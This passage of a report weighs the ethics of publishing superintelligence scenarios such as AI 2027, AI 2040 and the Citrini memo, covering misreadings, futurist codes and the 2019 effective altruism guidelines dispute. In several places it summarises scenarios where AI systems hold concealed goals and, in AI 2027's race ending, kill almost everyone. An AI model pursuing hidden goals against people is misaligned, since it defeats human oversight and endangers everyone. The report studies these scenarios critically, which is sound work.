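# Publishing speculative scenarios about artificial superintelligence: ethical guidelines and the harms of misreading

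## What superintelligence scenarios are and how they are misread

A superintelligence scenario is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence (AI) might come to surpass people at nearly every kind of mental work, and of what might happen next. Independent researchers, civil servants and think tanks write such scenarios, and financial analysts have written related ones about what very capable AI would do to an economy. Some authors describe what they expect to happen. Others describe a difficult case that a government can test its plans against, or the course they would like governments to take. Readers often cannot tell which kind they are reading, and much of the ethical debate about publishing scenarios concerns claims that readers took from them but their authors never made.

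### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Researchers do not generally recognise any existing system as superintelligent. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario AI 2027, gave his group's more exact definition in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. The system must outperform the best human by twice as much as the best human outperforms the median human. If the median person scores 100 on a test and the best person scores 160, a superintelligent system would have to score 280.

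Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, roughly the ability of skilled humans across most mental work, but authors set the threshold differently. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says in its overview *AGI* that the term commonly means a system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Lifland's group uses "top expert dominating AI", or TED-AI, which must beat the top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. Two people who write "AGI by 2030" can therefore be making claims of very different strength.

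Broadly, a scenario is a step-by-step account of one way the future could go, however likely its author thinks it is. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. Foresight practitioners, who explore possible futures to inform decisions, distinguish between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures, and may write about any of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used criteria for choosing its five AI scenarios that included plausibility and whether they would provoke thought.

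A recommendation scenario shows what its authors think should happen. A self-fulfilling scenario makes the events it describes more likely once it is published, as when a story about a bank's failure leads depositors to withdraw their money. A self-defeating scenario makes its events less likely, perhaps because a minister reads it and acts. Both effects can occur without anyone misunderstanding the text. Depositors who know the story is invented may still withdraw their savings because they expect other people to do so.

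### Four texts that recur

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They hoped to give specialists something concrete to dispute and to reach a wide public. In the story, a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. The plot then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the American systems turn out to serve human aims.

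The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario also meant as a forecast, though a very uncertain one. The foreword to the web edition calls the story a "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also says that it is one of many possible futures and not a recommendation. The print edition (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says that much of it is guesswork. Lifland, a co-author, told the AXRP podcast that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On large questions, such as whether the AI systems would share human goals, they tried to write what they thought most likely. But he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems.

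Scenario writers cannot just pick the most likely event at every step. Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3 per cent chance of occurring in any given month. It probably will not happen in any single month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. A story in which only the most likely thing happened each month would be unrealistically calm, so a good scenario has to include some events that were individually improbable.

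In July 2026 the same group published AI 2040: Plan A. It has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and its proposals are mainly for governments. In the story, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though its authors think it plausible enough to aim for. However, Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only America's consistently good choices are stipulated, while every other country behaves as the authors would expect. China's replies are therefore predictions that a critic can fairly test, as is the claim that superintelligence would otherwise come in 2030.

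The UK Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is for policymakers who want to see how a policy would fare in different futures. Its five scenarios combine different outcomes of six uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far states cooperate. The office describes the scenarios as "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely any of them is. In the most extreme, Take-Off, leading AI systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and have concealed goals. By Lifland's definitions, this level of ability is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

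"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", known as the Citrini memo, appeared in February 2026 and describes an economic collapse caused by AI that falls short of full superintelligence. James Van Geelen, chief executive of the investment research firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote it, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The memo is written as a note to investors from June 2028, looking back on a 38 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index and unemployment of 10.2 per cent (Fortune, 2026). In the preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and hope to prepare readers for "left tail risks", the investor's term for unlikely but very bad outcomes. Share prices dipped the week the memo appeared, and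 Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it might have contributed to the fall.

### Kinds of misreading

Misreading a scenario means taking from it a claim that its author neither made nor implied. Seven kinds of misreading matter for the rest of this report. The examples here are invented unless they name a real text.

Readers can mistake a possibility for a forecast. For example, a ministry might publish five scenarios for 2035, including one in which most call-centre jobs disappear, and a newspaper might report that the ministry expects this to happen. The mistake is easy to make with a set of scenarios because quoting one alone hides the fact that there were others.

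A related misreading is to take a worst case for the expected case, when the author chose the story because it is bad. Suppose a hospital asks for the most damaging credible account of an AI failure so that it can plan for one, and a councillor then complains that the hospital expects its wards to close. The Citrini scenario was open to this misreading because it described unlikely, bad outcomes in the voice of people who had lived through them.

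A more technical error is to confuse a forecast's modal year with its median date. The modal year is the year in which the forecaster thinks an event is most likely to happen, and the median date is the point by which the forecaster thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster names 2031 as the most likely year for some invention but gives that year only a one in eight chance. A blogger who writes that she puts even odds on the invention by 2031 has mistaken her modal year for her median. When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year, and their medians were later. Several newspapers afterwards missed this distinction.

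Readers also drop conditions when they repeat a claim. An analyst might write that AI progress will stall within a year if two particular countries stop exporting chips, and a reader might tell his colleagues only that AI progress will stall within a year. The Government Office for Science's scenarios all assume no policy response from the UK government, so that officials could try out their own. Anyone who repeats the harms in the Take-Off scenario as the office's view of 2030 leaves out that assumption.

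The usual error with a recommendation scenario is to read it as a prediction. For example, a campaigner describes a treaty she wants states to sign in 2034, and a reviewer calls her naive for expecting them to sign it. Another reader might make the same mistake and feel reassured. That could be worse, because the campaigner wrote the scenario to get people to work for the treaty.

Readers can mistake fiction for news. If someone writes a short story as a 2029 news bulletin about an AI system emptying a bank, and a screenshot circulates without the date, customers may telephone the bank. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the Citrini memo with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. The comparison fits the memo's form better than it fits investors' behaviour, because investors could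 sell shares without believing that it was already June 2028. They might have mistaken a possibility for a forecast, or they might have read the memo correctly and decided that the risk was larger than they had thought.

The last kind of misreading concerns action. An essayist writes that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone, and a reader concludes that he is justified in setting fire to a data centre. The essayist claimed only that one outcome would be very bad. To justify the fire, the reader must also assume that the outcome is likely, that the fire would make it less likely, that no milder action would work as well, and that he may harm other people to reduce the risk. A reader can accept the essayist's claim and reject all of these assumptions.

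### Bad foundations and honest disagreement

A scenario can cause harm even when readers understand it correctly. After AI 2027 appeared, two critics, Peter Johnson and a pseudonymous blogger called titotal, pointed out faults in the model behind its dates. Lifland told AXRP that his group changed the model in response to some of these criticisms. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he records that by July 2025 he had moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Someone who made plans in April 2025 around the model's original dates had read the scenario correctly. A clearer label on the story would not have helped them, because the problem was in the model.

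Disagreeing with a scenario is different from misreading it. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a trading firm, answered the Citrini memo with a strategy report that used current economic data, which Fortune presented as a demolition. Whether or not the report succeeded, finding the memo wrong does not in itself mean that Flight misread it. One way to tell disagreement from misreading is to ask whether the author would accept the critic's statement of the claim. By that test, a rebuttal can be sound and still fail to address the scenario's claim. If a scenario presents a crash in 2028 as an unlikely risk, evidence that the crash is unlikely does not contradict it, but evidence that the chain of causes could not work does. The test also protects critics from unfounded complaints of misreading, which an author under attack has an obvious motive to make.

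### Who causes a misreading

Authors cause some misreadings themselves. Lifland concedes that the name AI 2027 helped to fix attention on one year more than the group had anticipated. The scenario's wording can also mislead a careful reader. In a passage on uncertainty, AI 2027 says that over the course of 2027 AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to eclipsing all humans, and calls this "roughly our median guess". It adds that this could happen up to five times slower or faster, so the phrase seems to refer to the speed of the change, but a reader could easily think it refers to the year.

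Better guidance was available outside the scenario itself. When the scenario came out, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that most of the futures the team considered would unfold more slowly. The foreword did not include the explanatory note about modal and median years until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

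Other misreadings come from intermediaries, meaning anyone who passes a scenario on in altered form, such as a journalist, video maker, politician, analyst or chatbot. Many people know a scenario only through one of them. For example, some reporters credited Kokotajlo with figures that the group's website attributed to Lifland. Readers also make their own mistakes, for instance when they skip a plain notice on the first page or read only the title.

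Blame depends on which of these happened, and much depends on the word "implied" in the definition of misreading. If a title or a careless phrase implies a date, a reader who infers that date has read reasonably, and the author has communicated badly. If the author was clear and a newspaper cut the condition from a sentence, the newspaper is at fault. Often the author and the newspaper are both at fault. An author who buries a condition in a footnote can foresee that a hurried reporter will miss it, but the reporter still had a duty to look. The AI Futures Project took roughly this approach to the confusion over whose figures were whose. It maintained that the original label was clear, then changed the page to show Kokotajlo's figures first.

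## What existing ethics documents ask of authors

Blaming an author for a misreading assumes that authors owe their readers some standard of care. Doctors and lawyers have professional codes that set such standards, but nobody appears to have published one for people who write scenarios about superintelligence. Searches of the research literature and the wider web find only rules for related activities, such as advising clients about the future, publishing AI research and talking to the public about AI risk. Private rules may exist, since two of the most relevant documents, both from 2019, circulated privately for months before they became public.

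Among scholarly papers, the closest match is the ethics statement in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), a study that used fictional stories to explore how people reason about future medical AI. The researchers say that they framed every story as hypothetical and made no claims about real clinical products. They add that authors must put speculative harms and benefits in context, because stories can shape how readers think about AI. These researchers could control how participants encountered the stories, whereas someone who posts a scenario online loses that control once other people quote it.

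Patrick Butlin and Ted Lappas come closer to the problem of misreading in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), written for organisations whose work might lead to conscious machines. They hold that an organisation's first priority in communicating should be to avoid misleading the public, including through overconfident dismissals of machine consciousness. They argue that the slogan "Our mission is to solve consciousness" presents conscious AI as an exciting goal, while "Safe AI through understanding consciousness" does not. An author could examine a scenario's title in the same way, and the trouble over the year in AI 2027's title suggests this would be worthwhile. The principles bind only organisations that choose to adopt them, as PRISM says it has done in a document of the same title.

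Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* deals directly with publishing and makes six recommendations for limiting malicious use, accidents and other unintended results. However, the recommendations concern novel AI research, whose main danger is that somebody will use the findings, while a scenario can do harm even if it contains no findings.

### Codes for professional futurists

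Futurists, also called foresight practitioners, have argued about their professional ethics since at least 1973, according to *Ethical issues in futures studies* (Rhisiart, Poli and Brooks, 2015). Little of this discussion reached the public. In a 2006 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the futurist Jamais Cascio wrote that he was surprised to find that neither the World Future Society nor the Association of Professional Futurists had any public document on the subject.

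Cascio offered his own list of duties for futurists. They should not let a client's hopes for one outcome hide its consequences, and they should learn enough about the systems involved to avoid missing important effects. They should tell clients and audiences that forecasts are uncertain and explain why some outcomes are more likely than others. Their analysis should be unbiased, and they should be as open as possible about their process and consider the distant future. The whole list rests on a duty to people who do not exist yet, who will live with the results of today's choices.

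The Association of Professional Futurists has since drafted a *Code of Ethics* (2025, version 2025-10-1). A committee compared the codes of other professions and wrote a draft, and reviewers sent back more than 30 pages of comments. The association's board then commented too, but it has not formally adopted the code. The association says that the code provides basic standards and helps to prevent the misuse of foresight. The code leaves out futurists' social responsibilities and the difficult situations they often face, which the committee calls "thorny issues" and hopes to add later. The association's *APF Code of Ethics Feedback Form* describes this first version as limited to the methods of foresight and "not meant to be prescriptive".

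Nobody enforces the Association of Professional Futurists' code. The association plans an Ethics Advisory Council to give members confidential advice, but says the council is not meant to be an enforcer. Anyone worried about an ethical breach can email the association, and a team member will put them in touch with support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) takes a firmer line, describing its code for AI professionals as a basis for remediation when someone violates it. AAAI addresses the code to influencers and students as well as its own members, but it has no power over most of these people, and the code concerns professional conduct in general.

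JT Mudge, a futurist who teaches at the University of Houston, argued for a code before the association had one. In an essay on its website, Mudge, in *Our Ethical Responsibility*, compares scenarios to the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander must choose who will die under a runaway tram. Every scenario has winners and losers, he says, and futurists should name them. He gives six questions to ask about any piece of futures work:

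- Who is in the room, and who is missing?
- Does the work "colonize" the future, meaning that one vivid picture crowds out other people's?
- Where do the images come from, who is driving the work, and what is their agenda?
- How could this go wrong?
- Who wins and who loses?
- Which morals and values does the scenario involve?

The question about colonising the future applies fairly strongly to AI 2027, because its detailed story of an American race with China can become the starting point for everyone else's arguments. Mudge's remedy is to bring more people into the work. Another is to publish several scenarios together, as the Government Office for Science did.

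A professional code for futurists might not cover the people who write superintelligence scenarios, even if the profession agreed on one. Rhisiart and colleagues describe a survey by Gary and von der Gracht, who asked 142 experts in 29 countries about the future of foresight as a profession. The experts saw a 24 per cent chance that a global body would be setting and upholding standards for futurists in 2030, and certification was the path they wanted least. They expected other professions to absorb the futurists' methods instead. Superintelligence scenarios fit that expectation quite well. AI forecasters and a blogger wrote AI 2027, and an investment researcher and an entrepreneur wrote the Citrini memo. A code that binds members of a futurists' association would not apply to any of them unless they joined.

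*Mitigating Harm* is a United Nations Development Programme guide for practitioners in Asia and the Pacific. According to its public summary, foresight is never neutral, because powerful and privileged groups have mostly designed the processes by which people imagine the future. The guide provides questions to help groups notice their own assumptions and biases and think about justice and power. The summary mentions no way of checking whether anyone has used these questions.

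*Foresight Playbook* (Krishnan, Robele and colleagues, 2022), a handbook of methods from the same regional office, has a legal notice that makes the reader responsible for interpreting and using the material. This is a standard disclaimer, and the UNDP probably didn't intend it as an ethical position. Still, it puts the burden of a misreading on the reader, whereas the 2019 guidelines put much of it on the author.

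### The 2019 guidelines on the long-term future

The two 2019 guidelines came out of a disagreement within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members are longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. Most longtermists want above all to prevent human extinction. Others, who hold suffering-focused views, think preventing suffering matters most and worry about "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) held suffering-focused views. It worked on a guideline for each side with Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement.

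Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for the larger camp. The nine listed endorsers are five organisations, including Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the researchers Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. Beckstead asks writers to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to point out the assumptions that a suffering-focused reader might reject, such as that future lives will on average be worth living.

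That advice applies easily to superintelligence. A scenario may end with humanity surviving under an AI system's control. Whether this ending is good depends on assumptions about welfare and freedom that the author may have made without noticing.

*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) starts from the danger posed by a reader who combines three traits. This reader believes that the future will probably contain more bad than good, thinks he should act on his own estimate of what is best whatever common-sense morality and other people say, and takes ideas seriously enough to act on them in unconventional ways. Such a reader might decide that causing human extinction would be a kindness. EAF already discouraged people from acting alone on their own calculations, and it saw taking ideas seriously as central to effective altruism,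 so it asked writers to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

Vollmer and colleagues ask writers to check, before publishing, whether anyone could conclude that it might be good to cause extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it. They want writers to consider retellings too, since other people may garble the idea as they pass it on. In their checklist, they tell writers to "Model your least sophisticated reader" and ask whether that reader might think the future bleaker than the author does, which is almost exactly what happens when a reader mistakes a worst case for the expected case.

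Taken literally, the test would forbid almost any account of extinction, because someone could draw a terrible conclusion from it. Vollmer and colleagues avoid this by matching the response to the danger. They say a writer should reconsider publishing a text with a destructive idea at its core, but if readers could only infer the idea, the writer should look for ways to make that less likely. They also suggest sending risky material to researchers as a private document. Graphic descriptions of suffering and vivid descriptions of dystopian futures should appear only where the main point needs them, with enough context to prevent overreaction.

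For most superintelligence scenarios, the dangerous conclusion would be different. A reader of AI 2027's "race" ending is less likely to want extinction than to want to stop it, perhaps by attacking a laboratory. An author can apply the same test to that conclusion. But an author writing about catastrophe can't use the remedy of saying less about how the future could go badly, because that is the scenario's subject.

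Neither guideline has a formal way to enforce its advice on ordinary writing. Knutsson (2019) says he understood EAF's version to bind the people EAF employed or funded, but its text only encourages writers to follow it. Beckstead and Vollmer et al. both say, however, in nearly identical passages, that people who commit or advocate severe, plainly wrongful violence are not welcome in the movement, and they ask readers to report such people to named staff. They give armed bank robbery for a good cause as an example, but do not claim to settle the case of a factory farm break-in that ends in a fight with a guard.

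### The dispute over the 2019 guidelines

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, had worked for EAF's research institute on s-risks. EAF showed him both documents in July 2019. He objected, left the institute's list of affiliates, and published his complaint in October. He had written a paper on an argument about world destruction that challenged moral views like Beckstead's, so the guidelines were directly relevant to his work.

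He objected partly to the secrecy. EAF and Beckstead were trying to influence which ideas about ethics appeared in public, but the public could not see the guidelines. A reader who saw a favorable reference to Beckstead's doctoral thesis in a suffering-focused essay would not know that EAF's guidelines had suggested it.

Knutsson was also troubled by a $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy awarded EAF in July 2019, the same month EAF showed him the guidelines. Open Philanthropy named Beckstead as one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that EAF might not have received the grant without the guidelines, and he asked whether the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views. In an account published that November, Knutsson (2019) reports that EAF declined to answer his questions and that Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add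 to its web page about the grant.

These are his allegations, and he says he does not have conclusive evidence for all of them. They do not prove that anybody agreed to stay silent in exchange for a grant. But the Effective Altruism Foundation's review of 2019 supports part of his account. The foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase interest in s-risks among major funders, and cited the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. One man helped to shape the rules, worked for the funder and investigated the grant. That is a conflict of interest whether or not he attached a condition to the money, and readers of the resulting essays could fairly expect to be told about it.

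Knutsson says it would be fine to warn a philosopher to write carefully so that no extremist tries to kill people, but he objects to using such a warning to favour one side of a moral debate. The two are hard to separate in practice, because EAF sought to reduce the danger by reducing advocacy of a view that an officer at its funder rejected.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where EAF posted its review, thought the arrangement favored Beckstead's side. That side had to mention flawed futures and vast suffering, which nearly everyone already regards as bad, while EAF's side had to present arguments against its own moral views and soften its arguments against the other side's. EAF replied that the two sets of recommendations were fairly similar, since both asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main concerns while representing their own views honestly.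 It also said that balanced writing would persuade more people in the movement, and that most of the people it had consulted approved. The commenter still saw a difference but conceded that the arrangement might be fair.

The texts support much of the complaint. Beckstead does ask longtermists to be open about premises that their opponents reject, which the commenter's first description missed. However, Vollmer and colleagues ask suffering-focused writers to go beyond academic norms in citing the best arguments against their own views, and preferably to write about practical measures instead of how bad the future could be. Beckstead does not similarly ask longtermists to avoid their central claim. The unequal burden could be justified if one view is more likely to inspire violence, as EAF argued, but EAF said it knew of no specific case of wrongful aggression.

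The Effective Altruism Foundation conceded the point about secrecy. It listed the guidelines among its mistakes for the year, said it had not sought feedback systematically enough, and released both documents. It promised to reassess them at the end of 2020 and to drop them if they worked badly.

### Advice from campaigners and from a critic

In *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, advises anyone discussing the subject to use plain words and real incidents and to avoid hyperbole. It also advises speakers to listen before they argue and to admit what they do not know, since experts disagree. It recommends offering some hope and not frightening people for the sake of it.

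The center's advice is for conversations, in which a speaker can see that a listener has misunderstood. A scenario's author usually learns of a misunderstanding much later, if at all. Some of the advice also requires care when used in writing. For example, the center suggests mentioning real incidents, including a chatbot's encouragement of a teenager's suicide, and a writer who used that one would need to follow journalists' guidelines for reporting suicide.

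PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its *Communication Strategy* for supporters shares the center's preference for simple language, uncertainty and hope. It tells supporters not to say that AI will take over or that AGI will arrive within a given number of years. It asks them to avoid rumours, defer to experts and show their emotions. It also asks them to make individuals feel responsible, because "there are no adults in the room right now".

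The strategy is less consistent about uncertainty than this suggests. Some of the narratives PauseAI wants its supporters to push are unqualified predictions, such as that existing harms from AI will get worse with more powerful systems. Because a campaign aims to persuade, someone advising campaigners has a reason to admit uncertainty only where confidence would look foolish. Scenario authors who also advocate a policy, as the AI Futures Project does in AI 2040, face the same temptation.

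In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AGI and superintelligence has mostly been useless or dangerous. He says that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence with which to measure progress, and that nobody can check predictions about the arrival of superintelligence against earlier cases because it would be a unique event. He concludes that most such speculation therefore has no legitimate role in making policy.

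That conclusion is too strong for scenarios meant to test policies, such as the Government Office for Science's. An official can learn from them that a plan depends on one fragile assumption without believing any of the scenarios will happen. Grba's argument is stronger against scenarios that are also presented as forecasts.

Grba ends with what he calls "generic suggestions". He proposes that when speculation starts to influence important decisions, people from across society and from many disciplines should examine, challenge and correct it. They should ask whether it is fit for making policy and who might exploit it, and they should not neglect present problems for imagined ones. Grba addresses these proposals more to those who oversee AI than to authors, and he names no body to carry them out.

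### The duties compared

The table compares eight of these texts on six duties that an author might owe. "Partly" means that the text makes a related but weaker request. In its notes, the futurists' association describes the purpose and scope of its code but not the specific duties, so the table uses the lists by Cascio and Mudge for that profession. The UNDP row is based on the public summary of the guide.

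| Text | State assumptions | State uncertainty | Declare interests | Avoid foreseeable harm | Include those affected | Correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascio, for the IEET | Partly: be open about the process | Yes, and explain why some outcomes are likelier | Partly: resist the client's wishes | Yes, above all to future people | Partly: act in their interests | No |
| Mudge | Partly: examine sources | No | Partly: ask who drives the work | Yes: ask how it could go wrong | Yes | No |
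| UNDP | Yes | Not in summary | Partly: identify biases | Yes, in general terms | Partly: attend to power | Not in summary |
| Beckstead | Yes | Yes, about morals and the future | Partly: explain why an issue appears | Yes, especially extremism | Partly: consult the other camp | No |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Partly: give opposing arguments | Yes, about morals | No | Yes, in most detail | Partly: consult people who disagree | No |
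| Center for AI Safety | No | Yes | No | Yes: avoid scaremongering | Partly: listen first | No |
| PauseAI | No | Yes | No | Partly: inspire hope | No | No |
| Grba | No | Partly: treat speculation as unreliable | Partly: ask who may exploit it | Yes: do not neglect present problems | Yes | Yes, but by society at large |

The largest gap in these documents concerns the correction of errors. Grba wants corrections but does not make authors responsible for them. PauseAI bans rumours, which helps prevent errors, but does not explain what to do after making one. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, has proposed strategies against misinformation about superintelligence, but they are not a code for scenario authors. The AI Futures Project revised its model and added a note to its foreword, though none of these texts required it to.

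The duty to declare interests is nearly as weak. An analyst who publishes a story about a crash might own investments that would gain from one. A researcher who writes that AI is about to become dangerous might work for an organisation whose donations depend on that belief. Cascio and Mudge worry about clients who push a futurist towards a convenient answer, but neither plainly tells futurists to tell readers who the client is. Beckstead suggests in a footnote that writers be clear about why they have gone out of their way to raise an issue. Following that advice fully would have answered some of Knutsson's complaint.

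### Where the documents conflict

Some of this advice conflicts. PauseAI tells its supporters to make each listener feel personally responsible, since nobody else is in charge, while the Center for AI Safety warns against scaring people for the sake of it. These can be compatible, because a person can accept responsibility calmly, and PauseAI also wants its supporters to give hope. EAF's advice is harder to reconcile with PauseAI's. Vollmer and colleagues feared the reader who thinks that everything depends on his own judgment, and a scenario in which everyone dies, followed by a message that no one else will act, could encourage such a reader.

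The effect of an appeal to responsibility depends heavily on what readers think they are responsible for doing. If the appeal names no action, they have to choose one themselves. The Center for AI Safety suggests writing to elected representatives and telling them that AI will influence one's vote, which gives worried readers a modest, lawful action that they can share with others.

The same groups also disagree about emotion. PauseAI wants speakers to show their fear and anger, while EAF wants fewer vivid descriptions of terrible futures. An author could say in a preface that the research frightens her and still describe the deaths in her story only briefly. But a scenario is useful partly because it is vivid. A story can make officials notice that two hazards would occur in the same week, which they might miss in a list.

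The Center for AI Safety and PauseAI want authors to offer hope, while *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on routes to human extinction, deliberately contains no solutions. Its authors think solutions abound, but left them out because most involve a choice between security and liberty, and preventing extinction requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it. They also expect AI companies to advertise the benefits of AI thoroughly enough. Omitting solutions keeps a description of danger separate from an argument about who should rule. It also leaves a frightened reader with little to do, which the center warns about. Still, an author who thinks the outlook is poor cannot honestly add a cheerful ending just to make readers feel better.

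PauseAI's rule on dates would exclude the title AI 2027 and much of its content. Krishnan and colleagues also exclude predictions from foresight, because they consider the world too complex and volatile for forecasting to work. Cascio would allow a forecast if its author explains the uncertainty and gives reasons for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. His position seems the best of the three for a scenario like AI 2027, because an author who believes a dangerous technology may arrive in two years, and hides the date to avoid being wrong, withholds what a minister most needs to know.

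PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety want as little jargon as possible, while Beckstead warns against simplifications that leave readers confused about what the author believes. Authors can usually state their assumptions in plain words. For example, "If governments do nothing, this could happen by 2030" is short but keeps both the condition and the uncertainty. The two pieces of advice conflict more in slogans and titles, which have room only for the year.

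Cascio and Grba disagree about whose interests come first. Cascio thinks a futurist's duty is to the people who will live with the consequences of present choices. Grba thinks that talk of distant generations has helped the technology industry draw attention and money away from harms that are already happening. An author can reduce the conflict by including present harms where they belong in the story, but still has to decide how much space to give them. Grba would probably say that writing the scenario at all already puts future interests ahead of present ones.

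The documents disagree most about whether writers may stay silent. EAF recommends sharing some arguments only with other researchers, while PauseAI forbids its supporters to censor themselves for tactical reasons. Both claim to respect honesty. Vollmer and colleagues tell writers not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty wherever it conflicts with cooperation, but they do not count avoiding a subject as lying. PauseAI argues that if every organisation plays down its worries to protect its reputation, the public will hear from nobody who is worried, even though no one has said anything false.

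## Deciding whether to publish

An author with a finished scenario can post the whole text openly, publish it with less detail (perhaps leaving out how an attack works), send it only to a limited audience such as officials or safety researchers, or withhold it. Holding a scenario back is easier to undo than posting it openly, because the author can release a private draft later but cannot recall a text that strangers have copied.

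### What the detail is for

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, argues that many proposals for handling AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

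One proposal is that America should beat China in a race to AGI. The essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what America would then do with a lead of about a year. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, license the technology to China, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. A writer whose scenario continues past the end of the race has to answer that question, even though the proposal can be stated without doing so. Job retraining worked after earlier waves of automation because displaced workers could move into new jobs, but AGI might be able to do the new jobs too. A call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may turn out to mean little more than approval of democracy.

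The group also uses AI 2027 to test laws that make AI developers liable for harm. In the scenario, the leading American company is unsure whether its best system shares its aims, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability does not help the company decide whether to shut the system down. A supporter of liability might answer that she is worried about criminals misusing AI, so AI 2027 is the wrong scenario for her policy. The group accepts that reply and thinks it is worth arguing about which scenario is more plausible. It asks only that she write hers down.

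The most persuasive example comes from the group's own drafting. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI systems could outperform the best human programmers, but noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities to match. This is a single case, reported by people who favour the method. But a list of policies could have included both the pause and the verification technology without showing that the technology had to come first.

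The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks to writing scenarios. A story does not show which parts its authors are confident about, and adding phrases like "with 38% probability" to each event would make it unpleasant to read. It also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing a scenario can make authors more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they did not work out. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, or giving too much weight to the one future they have described. Psychologists have found that people rate easily imagined events as more likely, so an author may overrate a scenario she has imagined in detail. The group recommends footnotes, a short summary for busy officials, outside reviewers and several different scenarios.

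This is mostly an argument for writing scenarios, though, and much less for publishing them. A ministry could put its plan through the same test and keep the scenario private. Publication adds readers who may notice what the authors missed, as Johnson and titotal did with the model behind AI 2027's dates. A limited release to well-chosen critics would provide some of that scrutiny, but it might leave out people like these two, who examined the model without being asked.

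### The public's claim to know

A better reason to publish openly is that superintelligence would affect people nobody thought to consult. If developers and forecasters expect it within a few years, other people deserve to hear this while they can still influence what happens. Avin (2024) says in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that people who can give decision-makers diverse and well-informed scenarios have a responsibility to do so. He uses "decision-makers" broadly and expects citizens as well as officials to engage with the technology.

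If informed scenarios were withheld, people would still get ideas about the future from films and novels. Avin points out that these must entertain, that they tend to give AI a robot body, and that their creators are rarely held accountable for misleading people. A careful scenario at least gives readers something better to compare these stories with.

But Avin also says that experts' predictions about AI tend to fare poorly, and he borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how attention swings between utopia and catastrophe. AI 2027's two endings fit that description fairly well. A forecaster could also satisfy the public's claim by publishing only her probabilities and reasons, without a story. The reason to add a story is that more people will read and understand it, but this also means it can do more damage.

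### When the "if" disappears

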